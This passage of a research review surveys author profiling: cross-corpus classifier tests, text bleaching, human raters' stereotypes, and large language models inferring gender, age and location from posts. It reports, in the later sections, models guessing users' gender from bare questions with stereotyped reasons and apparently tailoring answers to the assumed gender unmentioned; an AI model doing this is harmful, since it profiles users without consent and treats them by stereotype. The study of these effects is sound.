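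Tests on other corpora and languages are hard to interpret. A classifier can fail even if the cues it learned were sound, because the new texts are shorter, their labels are less reliable or their writers are of different ages. It can also succeed because of content, since women may mention their husbands in any kind of text.

### Conversations and blogs

In *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024) trained classifiers on two English collections, the Blog Authorship Corpus and PAN13, and tested each classifier on both. PAN13 contains social media conversations from the 2013 PAN competition. They joined all the posts by each writer into one text. In the test sets, these texts average about 7,000 words for the blogs and 500 for PAN13.

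They tried seven learning methods. The most accurate were usually logistic regression on weighted word counts and RoBERTa, a neural language model pretrained on a large amount of general text, which they then trained on the labelled writers.

| Prediction and test texts | Classifier | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, blogs | RoBERTa | 79% | 69% |
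| | Logistic regression | 76% | 57% |
| Gender, PAN13 | RoBERTa | 64% | 55% |
| | Logistic regression | 60% | 51% |
| Age, blogs | RoBERTa | 76% | 38% |
| | Logistic regression | 69% | 40% |
| Age, PAN13 | RoBERTa | 65% | 37% |
| | Logistic regression | 56% | 39% |

When trained on PAN13 instead of on the blogs, RoBERTa still kept about two-thirds of its gain over the 50% baseline for gender when tested on the blogs, while logistic regression kept about a quarter. Logistic regression learns nothing about "hubby" from seeing "husband" in training. RoBERTa has already learned that such words are related, which probably helped, although the study didn't test this explanation.

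After training on PAN13, RoBERTa was more accurate on the blogs (69%) than on new texts from PAN13 (64%). The cues it had learned therefore also worked outside PAN13, and the blogs were easier to classify. Its accuracy on the blogs was still ten points lower than after training on blogs, and some of that difference must come from cues that it couldn't learn from PAN13.

### Why the age predictions failed

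Age predictions did much worse. On the blogs, neither classifier in the table reached the 42% baseline that Chen and colleagues reported, and none of their other five methods did either. The writers' different ages explain part of this failure.

| Age group | PAN13, training | PAN13, test | Blogs, training | Blogs, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10s | 3% | 7% | 33% | 43% |
| 20s | 56% | 36% | 33% | 42% |
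| 30s | 41% | 57% | 33% | 15% |

PAN13 contains very few teenagers, so a classifier trained on it is unlikely to predict that age group. Teenagers make up about 43% of the bloggers, so a classifier that never predicted them could classify at most 57% of the bloggers correctly. It could still have scored close to that, well above the baseline, if it reliably told people in their twenties from older people. The age cues in PAN13 must therefore have been of little use on the blogs, even allowing for the shortage of teenagers.

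In the other direction, a language model called BERT predicted age on PAN13 with 50% accuracy after training on blogs. This beat the reported baseline of 33%, but always choosing the oldest group would have been right for 57% of the test writers. By that standard, none of the seven methods usefully transferred age prediction in either direction.

### Style features that changed too

Besides topical words, Chen and colleagues examined 46 other features, including word length, readability, parts of speech, vocabulary richness and emotional tone. They used regression to find which features were associated with gender, holding the others and the writer's age constant.

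These associations also differed between the collections. Readability scores were linked to male writers in the blogs but not in PAN13. Adjectives were significant only in PAN13, and subordinating conjunctions only in the blogs. Of the six syntactic features, only auxiliary verbs and named entities were significant in both, and named entities depend heavily on topic, as the Twitter clusters showed.

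PAN13 also includes Spanish conversations. Women used more adjectives than men in English, but men used more in Spanish. Adverbs were associated with women in Spanish and with neither gender in English.

Some of these differences could come from sample size. With about 76,000 PAN13 writers, a correlation of 0.01 is significant, but with the 4,190 bloggers in the training set it would have to be about 0.03. That could explain why adjectives mattered only in PAN13. Sample size can't explain the readability result, which appeared only in the smaller sample, although readability is harder to measure in PAN13's shorter texts.

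A profiler that used only these 46 style features would also have to learn new weights for each collection. Style features therefore don't necessarily transfer better than content words, and poor transfer alone doesn't prove that a classifier relied on topic.

### Errors that follow the topic

RoBERTa's mistakes are better evidence that topic affects its predictions. Chen and colleagues used a program to sort the English PAN13 conversations into 100 topics, then checked which writers RoBERTa misclassified. Men who wrote about shoes, handbags or furniture were more likely to be taken for women, and women who wrote about games were more likely to be taken for men. The model was trained on four-fifths of the PAN13 writers and predicted the gender of the rest, so these errors don't come from a change of source.

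An example shows why such errors occur. Suppose that 70% of the people who write about handbags are women. The topic then adds log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to the score for "female". If a man's style contributes −0.5, his total is 0.35, and the classifier labels him a woman. If he wrote in the same style on a subject that equal numbers of men and women write about, his total would be −0.5, and the classifier would be right. Using the topic makes the classifier more accurate overall, because most people who write about handbags are women, but it concentrates the errors among the men who do.

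Topic was far from a complete guide, however. Men and women in the same age group mostly shared their five most common topics, and RoBERTa made errors about both genders on subjects such as marketing and religion. It also tended to choose "female" overall, mislabelling 48% of all the men and 34% of the women.

The errors were most common among teenage boys. RoBERTa labelled 63% of them as female in PAN13, compared with 47% of men in their twenties. In the blogs, the figures were 26% and 18%. This fits the finding from the blog studies that the words typical of young writers are often also typical of women.

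Advertising may also partly explain the handbag result. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* describes a manual check of a selection of PAN13 writers that removed apparent fakes, such as several "authors" selling the same product. Chen and colleagues removed people who pretended to be minors, but they don't mention removing sellers, and the two most common topics in their data were websites and marketing, and shoes and handbags. If some of the "men" writing about handbags were shops with invented profiles, their gender labels mean little.

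### Training on tweets and testing on something else

The main task in the 2016 PAN competition was to train a program on one kind of text and apply it to another. Twenty-two teams trained their programs on tweets, using 428 Twitter users for English, and the organisers tested the programs on other kinds of text. There were five age bands, from 18–24 to 65 and over. The table gives the best score on each test and the baseline for age. Equal numbers of men and women wrote the texts, so the baseline for gender is 50%.

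| Test texts | Writers | Gender, best | Age, best | Age, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English blogs | 78 | 75.6% | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Spanish blogs | 56 | 73.2% | 51.8% | 46.4% |
| English social media | 348 | 55.7% | 38.8% | 29.3% |
| Spanish social media | 64 | 70.3% | 35.9% | 31.3% |
| Dutch reviews | 500 | 61.8% | – | – |

The high blog scores came from tiny test sets. The 21 systems that attempted the English blogs averaged 60% for gender. If each had a true accuracy of 60% and their errors were independent, the luckiest would still have scored about 70% on 78 writers. On the larger English social media test, the best result was close to what luck alone would produce. The competition's overall winner scored exactly 50% on the Dutch reviews.

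Rangel and colleagues also compared these results with those from 2014, when teams trained and tested their programs on the same kind of text. The English and Spanish test sets were the same in both years. On the blogs, the programs trained on tweets generally did better than the 2014 programs. The organisers thought that tweets might be good training material because people write them spontaneously and researchers can collect many from each person, whereas labelled blogs are scarce. So training on a different genre can sometimes work better than training on a small sample of the right one. But the teams and methods had also changed, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the tweets alone.

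For Spanish social media, the best age accuracy fell from 48.9% in 2014 to 35.9%, while the best gender accuracy rose slightly, from 68.4% to 70.3%. For English social media, gender accuracy was only 54.2% in 2014, so a change of genre could not lower it much. Those texts came from PAN13, on which Chen and colleagues' classifiers also performed poorly.

Classifiers may have done better on the blogs because the organisers selected and labelled the bloggers and the Twitter users by the same method, which for Twitter started from people's LinkedIn profiles. The two groups may therefore have had similar jobs and interests, so some topical cues learned from one could have worked on the other. This would fit Medvedeva and colleagues' finding, reported in *ABI Neural Ensemble Model for Gender Prediction* (2019), that transfer worked only between sufficiently similar sources.

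### Dutch and Italian competitions

Two later competitions used larger test sets and more distant genres. *Overview of the Cross-Genre Gender Prediction Shared Task on Dutch at CLIN29* (Haagsma, Kreutz and colleagues, 2019) reports results from eight teams on tweets, YouTube comments and newspaper articles. Accuracy averaged 60.6% when teams trained and tested their programs on the same genre, and 53.7% when they trained on two genres and tested on the third. The best system's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 56.3%. One team had the highest accuracy on news, 68.9%, when it trained on news, but its two attempts without news in the training data scored 52.6% and 55.3%.

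The Italian competition of 2018 added children's essays and personal diaries. Average accuracy was 55.8% within a genre and 53.4% across genres. The drop is small mainly because accuracy within a genre was already close to chance. Programs trained without journalism all labelled almost every newspaper article as a woman's, and almost all the programs trained without YouTube comments labelled nearly every comment as a man's. Sarawgi and colleagues' classifier had made a similar mistake, attributing every political blog post to a man.

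The organisers suggested that people had overestimated how well profiling worked even within one genre. Earlier studies of Italian tweets had reached about 86%, but they had many tweets from each person, and the organisers suspected that some classifiers had partly learned to recognise individual authors. *CapetownMilanoTirana for GxG at Evalita2018* reports results consistent with this. Its word and character model identified gender with 74% accuracy in cross-validation on the training tweets, but with only 54.5% on the official test tweets. The model could have recognised individual people during cross-validation if their tweets appeared in both the data it was trained on and the data held out to test it.

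*TAG-it @ EVALITA2020* (Cimino, Dell'Orletta and Nissim, 2020) was a follow-up that kept the genre the same and changed only the topic. Teams trained their systems on Italian forum posts about 11 subjects, including cars, sport and anime, with 500 words from each writer. The gender test used writers from forums about games and role-playing games, which the training data did not include.

| Prediction | Topics | Baseline | Best accuracy |
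|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Included in training | 76.6% | 89.1% |
| Gender | New | 83.5% | 92.5% |
| Age, five bands | Included in training | 31.9% | 41.6% |
| Age, five bands | New | 28.8% | 40.9% |

The gender baselines are high because most of the forum users were men. A fairer measure is the average of the F1 scores for women and men, which is low for a program that labels everyone a man. The best average was 0.83 on familiar topics and 0.85 on new ones, so the change of topic did no visible harm. A simpler classifier that counted strings of words and characters fell from 0.68 to 0.62. Both winning systems used a language model already trained on general Italian text, as RoBERTa was on English. Age accuracy also barely fell, but it was already low.

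Italian also offers a cue that English lacks. *ABI Neural Ensemble Model for Gender Prediction* points out that Italian and Russian verbs, adjectives and nouns can show the speaker's gender, while Dutch ones rarely do. To say "I am tired", a woman writes "sono stanca" and a man "sono stanco". These endings can reveal the writer's gender whatever the topic. Cimino and colleagues didn't measure how much this cue helped, but it may be one reason gender could still be predicted when the topic changed. It would help much less with a single tweet, which may not contain any such word. The organisers attributed the improvement since 2018 to longer texts and better language models.

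Even recent language models don't always transfer well. The models in *Recipient Profiling* (2024) predicted the gender of a message's recipient, not its writer. On unfamiliar datasets, most scored between 51% and 58% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

### Replacing words with their outlines

In *Bleaching Text* (2018), van der Goot, Ljubešić and colleagues replaced each word with a rough outline of it. They illustrate this "bleaching" with the phrase "a bag of Doritos for lunch!" The program leaves the exclamation mark attached to the last word, so it treats "lunch!" as one item and records six of its traits.

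| Trait | Procedure | Result for "lunch!" |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Count the word in the training data and record only the order of magnitude | 1 |
| Length | Count the characters and put a zero in front | 06 |
| Punctuation | Merge letters and digits into W and keep everything else | W! |
| Type of punctuation | Do the same, but turn punctuation into P, emoticons into E and emoji into J | WP |
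| Shape | Turn capitals into U, small letters into L, digits into D and the rest into X, then shorten runs to two | LLX |
| Vowels | Turn vowels into V, other letters into C and the rest into O | CVCCCO |

For the shape, "lunch!" first becomes LLLLLX and then LLX. "Doritos" becomes ULL because it starts with a capital. The classifier then counts sequences of five symbols, so it can detect patterns such as an emoticon followed by four words.

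Most of the words' meaning disappears. "Husband" and "perhaps" both have seven letters and the vowel pattern CVCCVCC, so they look identical unless one is much more common than the other. The classifier can no longer use "my husband" as a clue about the writer or "software" as a clue about the topic. It can still use emoji, question marks and capital letters, which mostly reflect how someone writes.

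The researchers tested this on Twitter users in five languages, with 200 tweets per user and equal numbers of women and men. They compared it with a model that used the same kinds of word and character features as the winner of the 2017 PAN competition. In the cross-language tests, they trained each model on four languages and used it to predict the gender of users who wrote in the fifth.

| Language tested | Words, same language | Bleached, same language | Words, other languages | Bleached, other languages |
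|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69.3% | 66.1% | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| Dutch | 81.3% | 71.8% | 50.0% | 69.2% |
| French | 80.8% | 68.3% | 53.8% | 65.4% |
| Portuguese | 86.0% | 68.1% | 63.8% | 58.9% |
| Spanish | 85.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| *Average* | 80.5% | 68.8% | 56.3% | 63.9% |

Word models scored nearly 12 percentage points higher than outline models within a language, but more than seven points lower across languages. Across languages, the outline models kept about three-quarters of their gain over the 50% baseline, while the word models kept about a fifth. Portuguese was the exception, because it shares so much vocabulary with Spanish. A word model trained only on Portuguese scored 64.8% on Spanish, compared with 50.2% for one trained only on Dutch.

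The comparison is somewhat unfair to content words, though, because a model that was never trained on Dutch can't make use of "voetbal", even if Dutch men, like English men, tweet more about football. To allow for this, van der Goot and colleagues also tested multilingual embeddings, which assign similar lists of numbers to words with similar meanings in different languages. These averaged 59.8%, better than the raw words but not as good as the outlines. For Spanish they reached 71.3%, the best result of any method across languages. Some gender differences in content therefore do carry over, provided the classifier can recognise the words.

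The outlines also had an advantage because all the texts came from Twitter. The strongest cues across the five languages were emoji and emoticons for women, and quotation marks and question marks for men. People use these in similar ways on Twitter in all five languages, but not necessarily in a diary or a newspaper.

### The same outlines in other genres

*CapetownMilanoTirana for GxG at Evalita2018* tested bleaching on the five Italian genres by training on four and evaluating on the fifth, so the language stayed the same while the writing conventions changed.

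| Genre tested | Words, same genre | Bleached, same genre | Words, other genres | Bleached, other genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diaries | 73% | 67% | 64% | 53% |
| YouTube comments | 60% | 59% | 53% | 53% |
| Tweets | 73% | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Children's essays | 55% | 53% | 58% | 53% |
| Journalism | 65% | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| *Average* | 65% | 60% | 57% | 52% |

Here the outlines were close to chance on every new genre, and words did at least as well each time. Words kept nearly half of their gain over the baseline, while outlines kept only about a quarter. The samples were small, with 200 training texts each for diaries, essays and journalism, but the pattern is the opposite of the one across languages. One of the Dutch teams also tried bleached text and, according to Haagsma and colleagues, likewise found words and other lexical features most effective overall.

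The evidence for using words on familiar text is therefore much stronger than the evidence that abstract features work well on new languages or genres. Words are the better choice for profiling users of a platform when labelled examples from it are already available, since they beat the outlines in all five languages and all five Italian genres. In a new language, the outlines may do better, but their accuracy is likely to be about 64% with 200 tweets per person, and the advantage may vanish if the genre changes too.

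### Grammar without vocabulary

Grammatical differences may hold across languages better than differences in punctuation and word length. In *Cross-lingual Syntactic Variation over Age and Gender*, Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard analysed the sentence structure of online reviews in several languages and found some age and gender differences in more than one. Women, for example, were more likely to join verb phrases, as in "opened the box and read the label". A difference that recurs across languages is more likely to be a general trait than one found in a single corpus. But men and women may have reviewed different products, the problem Koolen and van Cranenburgh raised about online reviews.

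Grammar predicts gender most accurately in tests that can't separate the effect of gender from individual authors' styles. Soler-Company and Wanner (2017), in *On the Relevance of Syntactic and Discourse Features for Author Profiling*, used 1,793 chapters from novels by nine women and nine men, including Jane Austen and Charles Dickens. Their syntactic features included the frequency of each part of speech, the grammatical relations between words, and the depth and width of each sentence's tree diagram. These features alone identified the author's gender with 88.9% accuracy, while the best model based on common word sequences reached 79.3%.

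The same syntactic features also identified which of the 18 novelists had written a chapter 82.8% of the time. Suppose a program knew nothing about gender in general and simply looked up the gender of whichever novelist it recognised. If it guessed at random on the other 17.2% of chapters, its accuracy on gender would be

82.8 + 17.2 / 2 = 91.4%

That is higher than the 88.9% for syntax, so recognising the novelists could account for the whole result. To show that grammar reveals gender, the researchers would have had to test on novelists who were not in the training data.

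*Gender and Language Use in Changing Demographics* (2018) reports a classifier that used only grammatical features to distinguish scientific papers by women from papers by men, with 90.0% accuracy. There were 1,739 papers by men and 362 by women, so the researchers duplicated some of the women's papers before training to balance the groups. If copies of the same paper ended up in both the training and test sets, the classifier could have recognised them. It correctly identified all of the women's papers but only 76% of the men's, a pattern that such duplication would tend to produce. None of the individual grammatical features the researchers had examined earlier differed significantly by gender after they corrected for the number of tests.

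Removing content words can clearly help identify individual authors. *Authorship identification under domain shift* describes a 2026 study by Nini and colleagues that replaced selected content words with their parts of speech, so that "my husband loves software" might become "my NOUN VERB NOUN". This improved their identification method on all 12 collections they tested, and raised its score on one collection of film reviews from 0.751 to 0.831. The survey adds that removing words doesn't guarantee better identification. A method that works for individuals also may not work for groups, because one woman's sentences can be highly distinctive without resembling those of other women.

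## Cues used by human readers and large language models

Researchers can see which words affect a word-counting classifier's guesses by reading its list of weights. People and large language models have no such list, so researchers have to find their cues by comparing thousands of guesses with the texts, changing the texts and seeing how the guesses change, or asking for the reasons behind the guesses.

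### A guessing game with tweets

Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, describe an online game in which players guessed the gender and age of 200 Dutch Twitter users. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets from each user. The researchers had replaced the names in the tweets with similar ones and masked links and usernames, but left the subject matter unchanged. The game produced 41,989 usable guesses, about 210 for each user.

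Players who made at least seven guesses guessed gender correctly 71% of the time on average, close to the 69% of a word-count classifier on the same tweets. The majority vote was right for 84% of users. If every guess had an independent 71% chance of being right, a majority of 210 players would almost never be wrong. The tweets of the other 32 users must therefore have misled most players in the same way. The classifier also got 21 of these users wrong.

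One of the 32 was a 16-year-old boy whose tweets included hearts and "loveyou". Of the 181 players who judged him, 77% thought he was female. He talked mostly with female friends, and the researchers suggest that he may have adapted his style to theirs. 96% of players recognised a 15-year-old girl as female; she wrote about seeing her friends and greeted them with "Hiiiiii schatjesss" ("Hiiiiii cutiesss"). For a 40-year-old woman who joked about the fall of the Dutch government, the figure was 46%. Her tweets differed from the girl's in both subject and style, so these examples can't show which mattered more.

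Players' guesses about age were off by 4.8 years on average. They guessed too high for the youngest users and too low for users from their late twenties onwards, with the largest errors for the oldest. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people between about 30 and 55 use the most standard language, perhaps because of pressure at work, which leaves readers fewer clues. The pattern may also arise partly because unsure players tend to pick a middling age, which is too high for a teenager and too low for a 50-year-old.

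Players didn't improve, even though the game showed them the right answer after every guess. But few played for long, and nobody made more than 18 guesses in a session.

### Stereotypes and the errors they cause

Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, looked for the cues behind such guesses. They used the English tweets of 2,607 users from Burger and colleagues' Twitter data. Nine paid raters judged each user, and each rater saw 20 tweets. Individual raters were right about gender 75.7% of the time and the majority vote was right 85.8% of the time, much better than the raters in Burger's multilingual test.

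A word-count classifier identified the gender of the same users with 82.9% accuracy. Combining its predictions with the raters' guesses raised accuracy to 87.7%, so people and the classifier were partly using different evidence. People more often mistook men for women, while the classifier more often mistook women for men.

The researchers sorted the vocabulary into 1,000 clusters of related words and measured how strongly the use of each cluster correlated with the raters' guesses and with the truth. They did the same for age with another 826 users. In the table, positive numbers mean "female" or "older".

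| Trait | Words | Correlation with guesses | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | loving, pretty, beautiful | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| | hair, shave, eyebrows | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| | players, teams, athletes | −0.37 | −0.28 |
| | million, billion | −0.28 | −0.21 |
| Age | bill, union, gov | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| | golf, sport, racing | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | school, snapchat, crying | −0.26 | −0.05 |

Nearly all the gender cues pointed in the right direction. Flekova and colleagues concluded that the raters' stereotypes were mostly accurate but that raters relied on them too heavily, because the cues correlated more strongly with the guesses than with the truth. They also found that the more "female" words a man used, the more likely raters were to mistake him for a woman.

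Neither result proves that raters exaggerated. Someone who gave every cue exactly the right weight would also misjudge men who write about hair, just as the classifiers in the cross-corpus tests misjudged men who wrote about handbags. Their guesses would also correlate with each cue more strongly than the truth does. For the best linear prediction of gender,

correlation of cue with guesses = correlation of cue with truth / correlation of guesses with truth

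If the best guesses had a correlation of 0.8 with actual gender, their correlation with "loving, pretty, beautiful" would be 0.35 / 0.8 ≈ 0.44. The correlation for the raters' guesses was 0.42.

The age results are better evidence of mistaken stereotypes. Raters thought that users who wrote about golf were older and that users who wrote "school", "snapchat" or "crying" were younger, but neither golf nor those words correlated significantly with age in this sample. Raters also associated angry words with youth, although these had almost no relationship with age.

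The raters scored their confidence from 1 to 5. On average, they were more confident when they were right about gender (3.47) than when they were wrong (2.84). Their confidence about gender rose when users mentioned husbands, wives and other relatives, or clothes and hair, and their confidence about age rose with talk of school, homework and college. These cues are mostly about the writer's life, and only a few of the strongest confidence cues, such as "happyyyy", are purely about writing style.

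### Tweets chosen to mislead readers

Preoţiuc-Pietro, Guntuku and Ungar (2017), in *Controlling Human Perception of Basic User Traits*, tested whether showing readers different tweets by the same user changed what they thought of that user. They used Sap and colleagues' model to score up to 3,200 tweets from each of 100 women and 100 men. They then showed some raters 20 random tweets per user, others the 20 that scored as most typical of the user's own gender, and others the 20 that scored as most typical of the other gender.

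| Tweets shown | Accuracy of one rater | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Most typical of the other gender | 55.7% | 61.6% |
| Random | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| Most typical of the user's own gender | 91.3% | 95.5% |

All the tweets were genuine, but the choice of tweets changed an individual rater's accuracy by more than 35 percentage points. Men were easier to disguise than women. When shown the misleading tweets, raters mistook men for women 53% of the time but still recognised women 64% of the time.

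The experiment shows that people respond to much the same vocabulary as the classifier. It doesn't separate topic from style, because the selected tweets differed in both, and Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues acknowledge that topic explains part of the result. Some of the misleading words had little to do with the writer. One man's tweet contained "husband" because he was asking about someone else's, and one woman's contained "wife" because she was discussing the television series *The Good Wife*. Readers can tell this from the rest of the sentence, which a model that counts single words doesn't use. This may be one reason the raters stayed above 50%.

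Age was harder to manipulate. The 200 users in that test were between 15 and 34, with an average age of 24.5. Raters' guesses averaged 22.0 for the youngest-looking tweets, 23.3 for random ones and 26.4 for the oldest-looking ones.

### Rating the style instead of the writer

Readers may also disagree about what sounds feminine or masculine. In *Feels Feminine to Me*, Chen, Falk and colleagues (2025) asked 130 people in the United States to rate the style of 510 short texts from "very feminine" to "very masculine", with "neutral" in the middle. Each text received ten ratings. The researchers asked how the writing came across and did not mention guessing the writer's gender.

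They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The raters reached only 0.22, or 0.31 when the researchers counted just the most confident ratings. Flekova and colleagues' raters had reached 0.40 when guessing gender, but they saw 20 tweets at a time and had to pick one of two answers. When ten raters repeated the task six months later, their agreement with their own earlier ratings averaged only 0.51 on weighted kappa, a similar scale.

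The researchers then checked which of 114 countable features predicted the ratings. Both function words and affective words, which express emotion or attitude, were among the predictors. Joyful and positive words, pronouns and interjections such as "wow" made a text seem more feminine. Adverbs and words expressing dominance, such as "vital" in advice to the reader, made it seem more masculine. Earlier studies had linked adverbs to female authors, so features that seem masculine to readers aren't always typical of men's writing.

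Together, the features explained only about 11% of the variation in how feminine or masculine raters judged the texts to be. Female raters also gave slightly more feminine ratings than male raters did.

The ratings may reflect more than style, because Chen and colleagues didn't hold content constant. Texts from PAN13, which more often dealt with business, medicine and research, seemed more masculine than texts from the other two sources, which dealt more with books, music videos and parties. The instructions also listed features that people associate with each style, such as a collaborative tone. The researchers added this list because pilot raters had found the task confusing, but recognised that it could have influenced the results.

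### Profiling without training data

A user can give a large language model someone's posts and ask it to profile the writer, without first training it on labelled examples. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and asked for eight attributes, including sex, age, location and income. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% accuracy overall, 97.8% for sex and 78.3% for age.

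These figures measure agreement with human readers, because the researchers had no reports from the Reddit users themselves. The researchers read each profile, with access to search engines and the names of the forums, and labelled whatever they could work out. They found enough evidence to label sex in 311 of the 520 profiles and age in only 149, then left out the labels they were least sure of. They had also chosen forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. GPT-4 therefore did well on people who had left clues that a careful reader could find, and its accuracy could be much lower on people who reveal less.

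Khan and colleagues ran a harder test on 93,591 comments by 208 Reddit users, after filtering out direct self-disclosures. They took the labels from the short tags users attach to their names. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, identified sex with 88.5% accuracy and age with 80.8% when it worked from a graph of the people, places and activities in each user's comments. An age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. With a simpler method, in which the model read the comments directly, it identified sex with 93.8% accuracy. A profiler with hundreds of comments to read therefore does not need direct statements, although these users could still reveal a great deal through their subjects and life circumstances.

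Newer models can also infer gender from very little text when it contains a name. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-5 identified gender with 91% accuracy from usernames alone. Conversations with a chatbot seem to reveal users' interests more readily than details about their families. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.2's inferences about interests earned high scores 80% of the time, compared with 45% for inferences about family.

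Many recent tests use SynthPAI, a collection of invented online comments, because real labelled profiles raise privacy problems. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that its texts come with attributes that language models can reliably infer. High scores on SynthPAI are therefore partly a result of how the collection was made.

### From "hook turn" to "husband"

A self-disclosure such as "I'm 34" or "my husband" gives a language model the most direct evidence. Other clues require knowledge of the world. In one of Staab and colleagues' examples, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. A word-count classifier could learn this cue only if its training data included enough Melbourne writers who mentioned hook turns.

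References to life stage can suggest a writer's age even if the writer never gives a number. Mentioning university deadlines, for example, suggests a different age range than mentioning a child's school. Subject matter and phrasing provide weaker evidence of gender and age, since many women write about software and many adults use slang.

Staab and colleagues tested how much the direct evidence mattered by running the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, which masked places, dates, ages, organisations and words for types of people, such as "husband". They had rated how hard each attribute was to infer, from 1 (easiest) to 5. This table combines age, location, occupation, place of birth and income. The test didn't cover sex.

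| Difficulty | GPT-4, original text | GPT-4, anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking reduced accuracy most at level 1, where writers had often stated the attribute outright. At level 3, where a reader had to reason from context, accuracy fell by only 14 points. It fell more at level 4, which fits the same explanation because those cases often depended on looking up something specific, such as a local event, whose name the tool had removed. Direct statements therefore matter a great deal when present, but GPT-4 could often infer the attribute without them. The test can't show whether it then relied on the remaining subject matter or on phrasing, because the tool left both in place.

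### Three answers about happiness

Lee's test of six language models, cited in the introduction to profiling for the models' overconfident errors, comes closer to holding the subject constant, because the three writers were students who had answered the same biology exam question: what is happiness, and are you happy? The models had to match the answers to a list of writers, which consisted of a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. In a separate condition, they had to estimate the writers' ages without the list.

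| Model | Answers matched correctly | 17-year-old's age estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 0% |

Random guessing would match a third of the answers correctly. An age estimate counted as correct if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. Even the best models were much worse at estimating age than at matching, which they could do partly by ruling out the other two writers.

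The 17-year-old's answer is abstract and cautious. He calls happiness a concept with "numerous interpretations" and isn't sure whether he is happy. Lee concludes that the models associated formal phrasing with maturity. But the answers differ in content too. The 28-year-old woman mentions her home, clothes and car, and the 45-year-old man wants season tickets for a hockey team. The exam question set the general topic, but the students chose what to say about it.

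Another problem is that the matching rules allowed only one answer per writer. A model that attributed the hockey answer to the 17-year-old therefore had to attribute his actual answer to an adult, however it interpreted the formal phrasing. According to some of its later explanations, DeepSeek had treated enthusiasm for sport as adolescent, which suggests that this happened. The labels also combined age with gender. The three weakest models most often attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman, possibly because they classified it as female.

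The models' guesses also depended on the instructions. Telling the models that the answers came from "a community-college biology final" lowered Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%. Reminding them that writers may adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. The three answers were the same each time, so changing a model's assumptions about the situation was enough to change how it interpreted them.

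### Guessing from a question alone

Language models often guess when the text contains almost no evidence. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, education, income level and location. The researchers had removed questions containing names, pronouns or other explicit clues. The questions had no real writers, so the study could not score accuracy and instead measured how often the models guessed when they should have declined.

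Several models, including Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, guessed almost every time. GPT-4.1 Mini gave a gender for 210 of the 212 questions and chose "male" for 157 of them. GPT-5 almost always declined to guess. The original prompt asked for a guess, so the high rates partly reflect that request. When the prompt instead said not to guess without evidence, most models made almost no guesses about gender or race.

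The models' stated reasons followed gender stereotypes, associating technology, finance and technical language with men, and care, education, hospitality and household planning with women. For the cruise question, one model chose "female" because women supposedly plan leisure trips in advance.

Panda and colleagues controlled self-disclosure well but let topic vary from question to question. Their results show that topic alone can prompt a guess, but not how much the wording adds. The study didn't include age.

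The guesses can also influence how a model answers. The researchers compared three models' ordinary answers with those the models gave when told the user was male or female. The ordinary answers were slightly closer to those for the gender the model had guessed. The differences were small, but they suggest that a chatbot may adjust to an assumed gender without mentioning it.

### Different cues for the same group

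Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked for the same advice while varying the cue to the user's race or gender. They used 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law. The cue was a typical first name, an earlier conversation by someone of that race or gender, or an explicit label. For race, they also rewrote some requests in African American English. They then compared the advice from GPT-5.2 and two smaller models.

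Different cues for the same group often had different effects. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least one cue suggested that the model favoured one racial group while another suggested the reverse. The same was true of gender. A researcher who used only one cue would have found a difference in the opposite direction from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

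This design controls content better than the others because the underlying request stays the same. Names and labels change little else in the text, but earlier conversations introduce new subjects, and dialect changes the request's grammar and reading level. Tonneau and colleagues found that reading level predicted the advice in all nine combinations, so some apparent effects of race or gender may be due to the complexity of the text.

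An experiment that changes only first names can show how a model responds to names, but not how it would respond to a woman who reveals her gender through her topics or phrasing. This limit applies whether the experiment measures the model's advice or its guesses about a writer's gender or age.

### Do a model's reasons show which cue it used?

GPT-4's explanation of the "hook turn" guess is easy to believe because the phrase is rare and points to one place. But guesses about gender and age usually have many possible causes. For example, a model that labels a writer female and cites "my hubby" may have relied just as much on the exclamation marks or on a story about a hairdresser.

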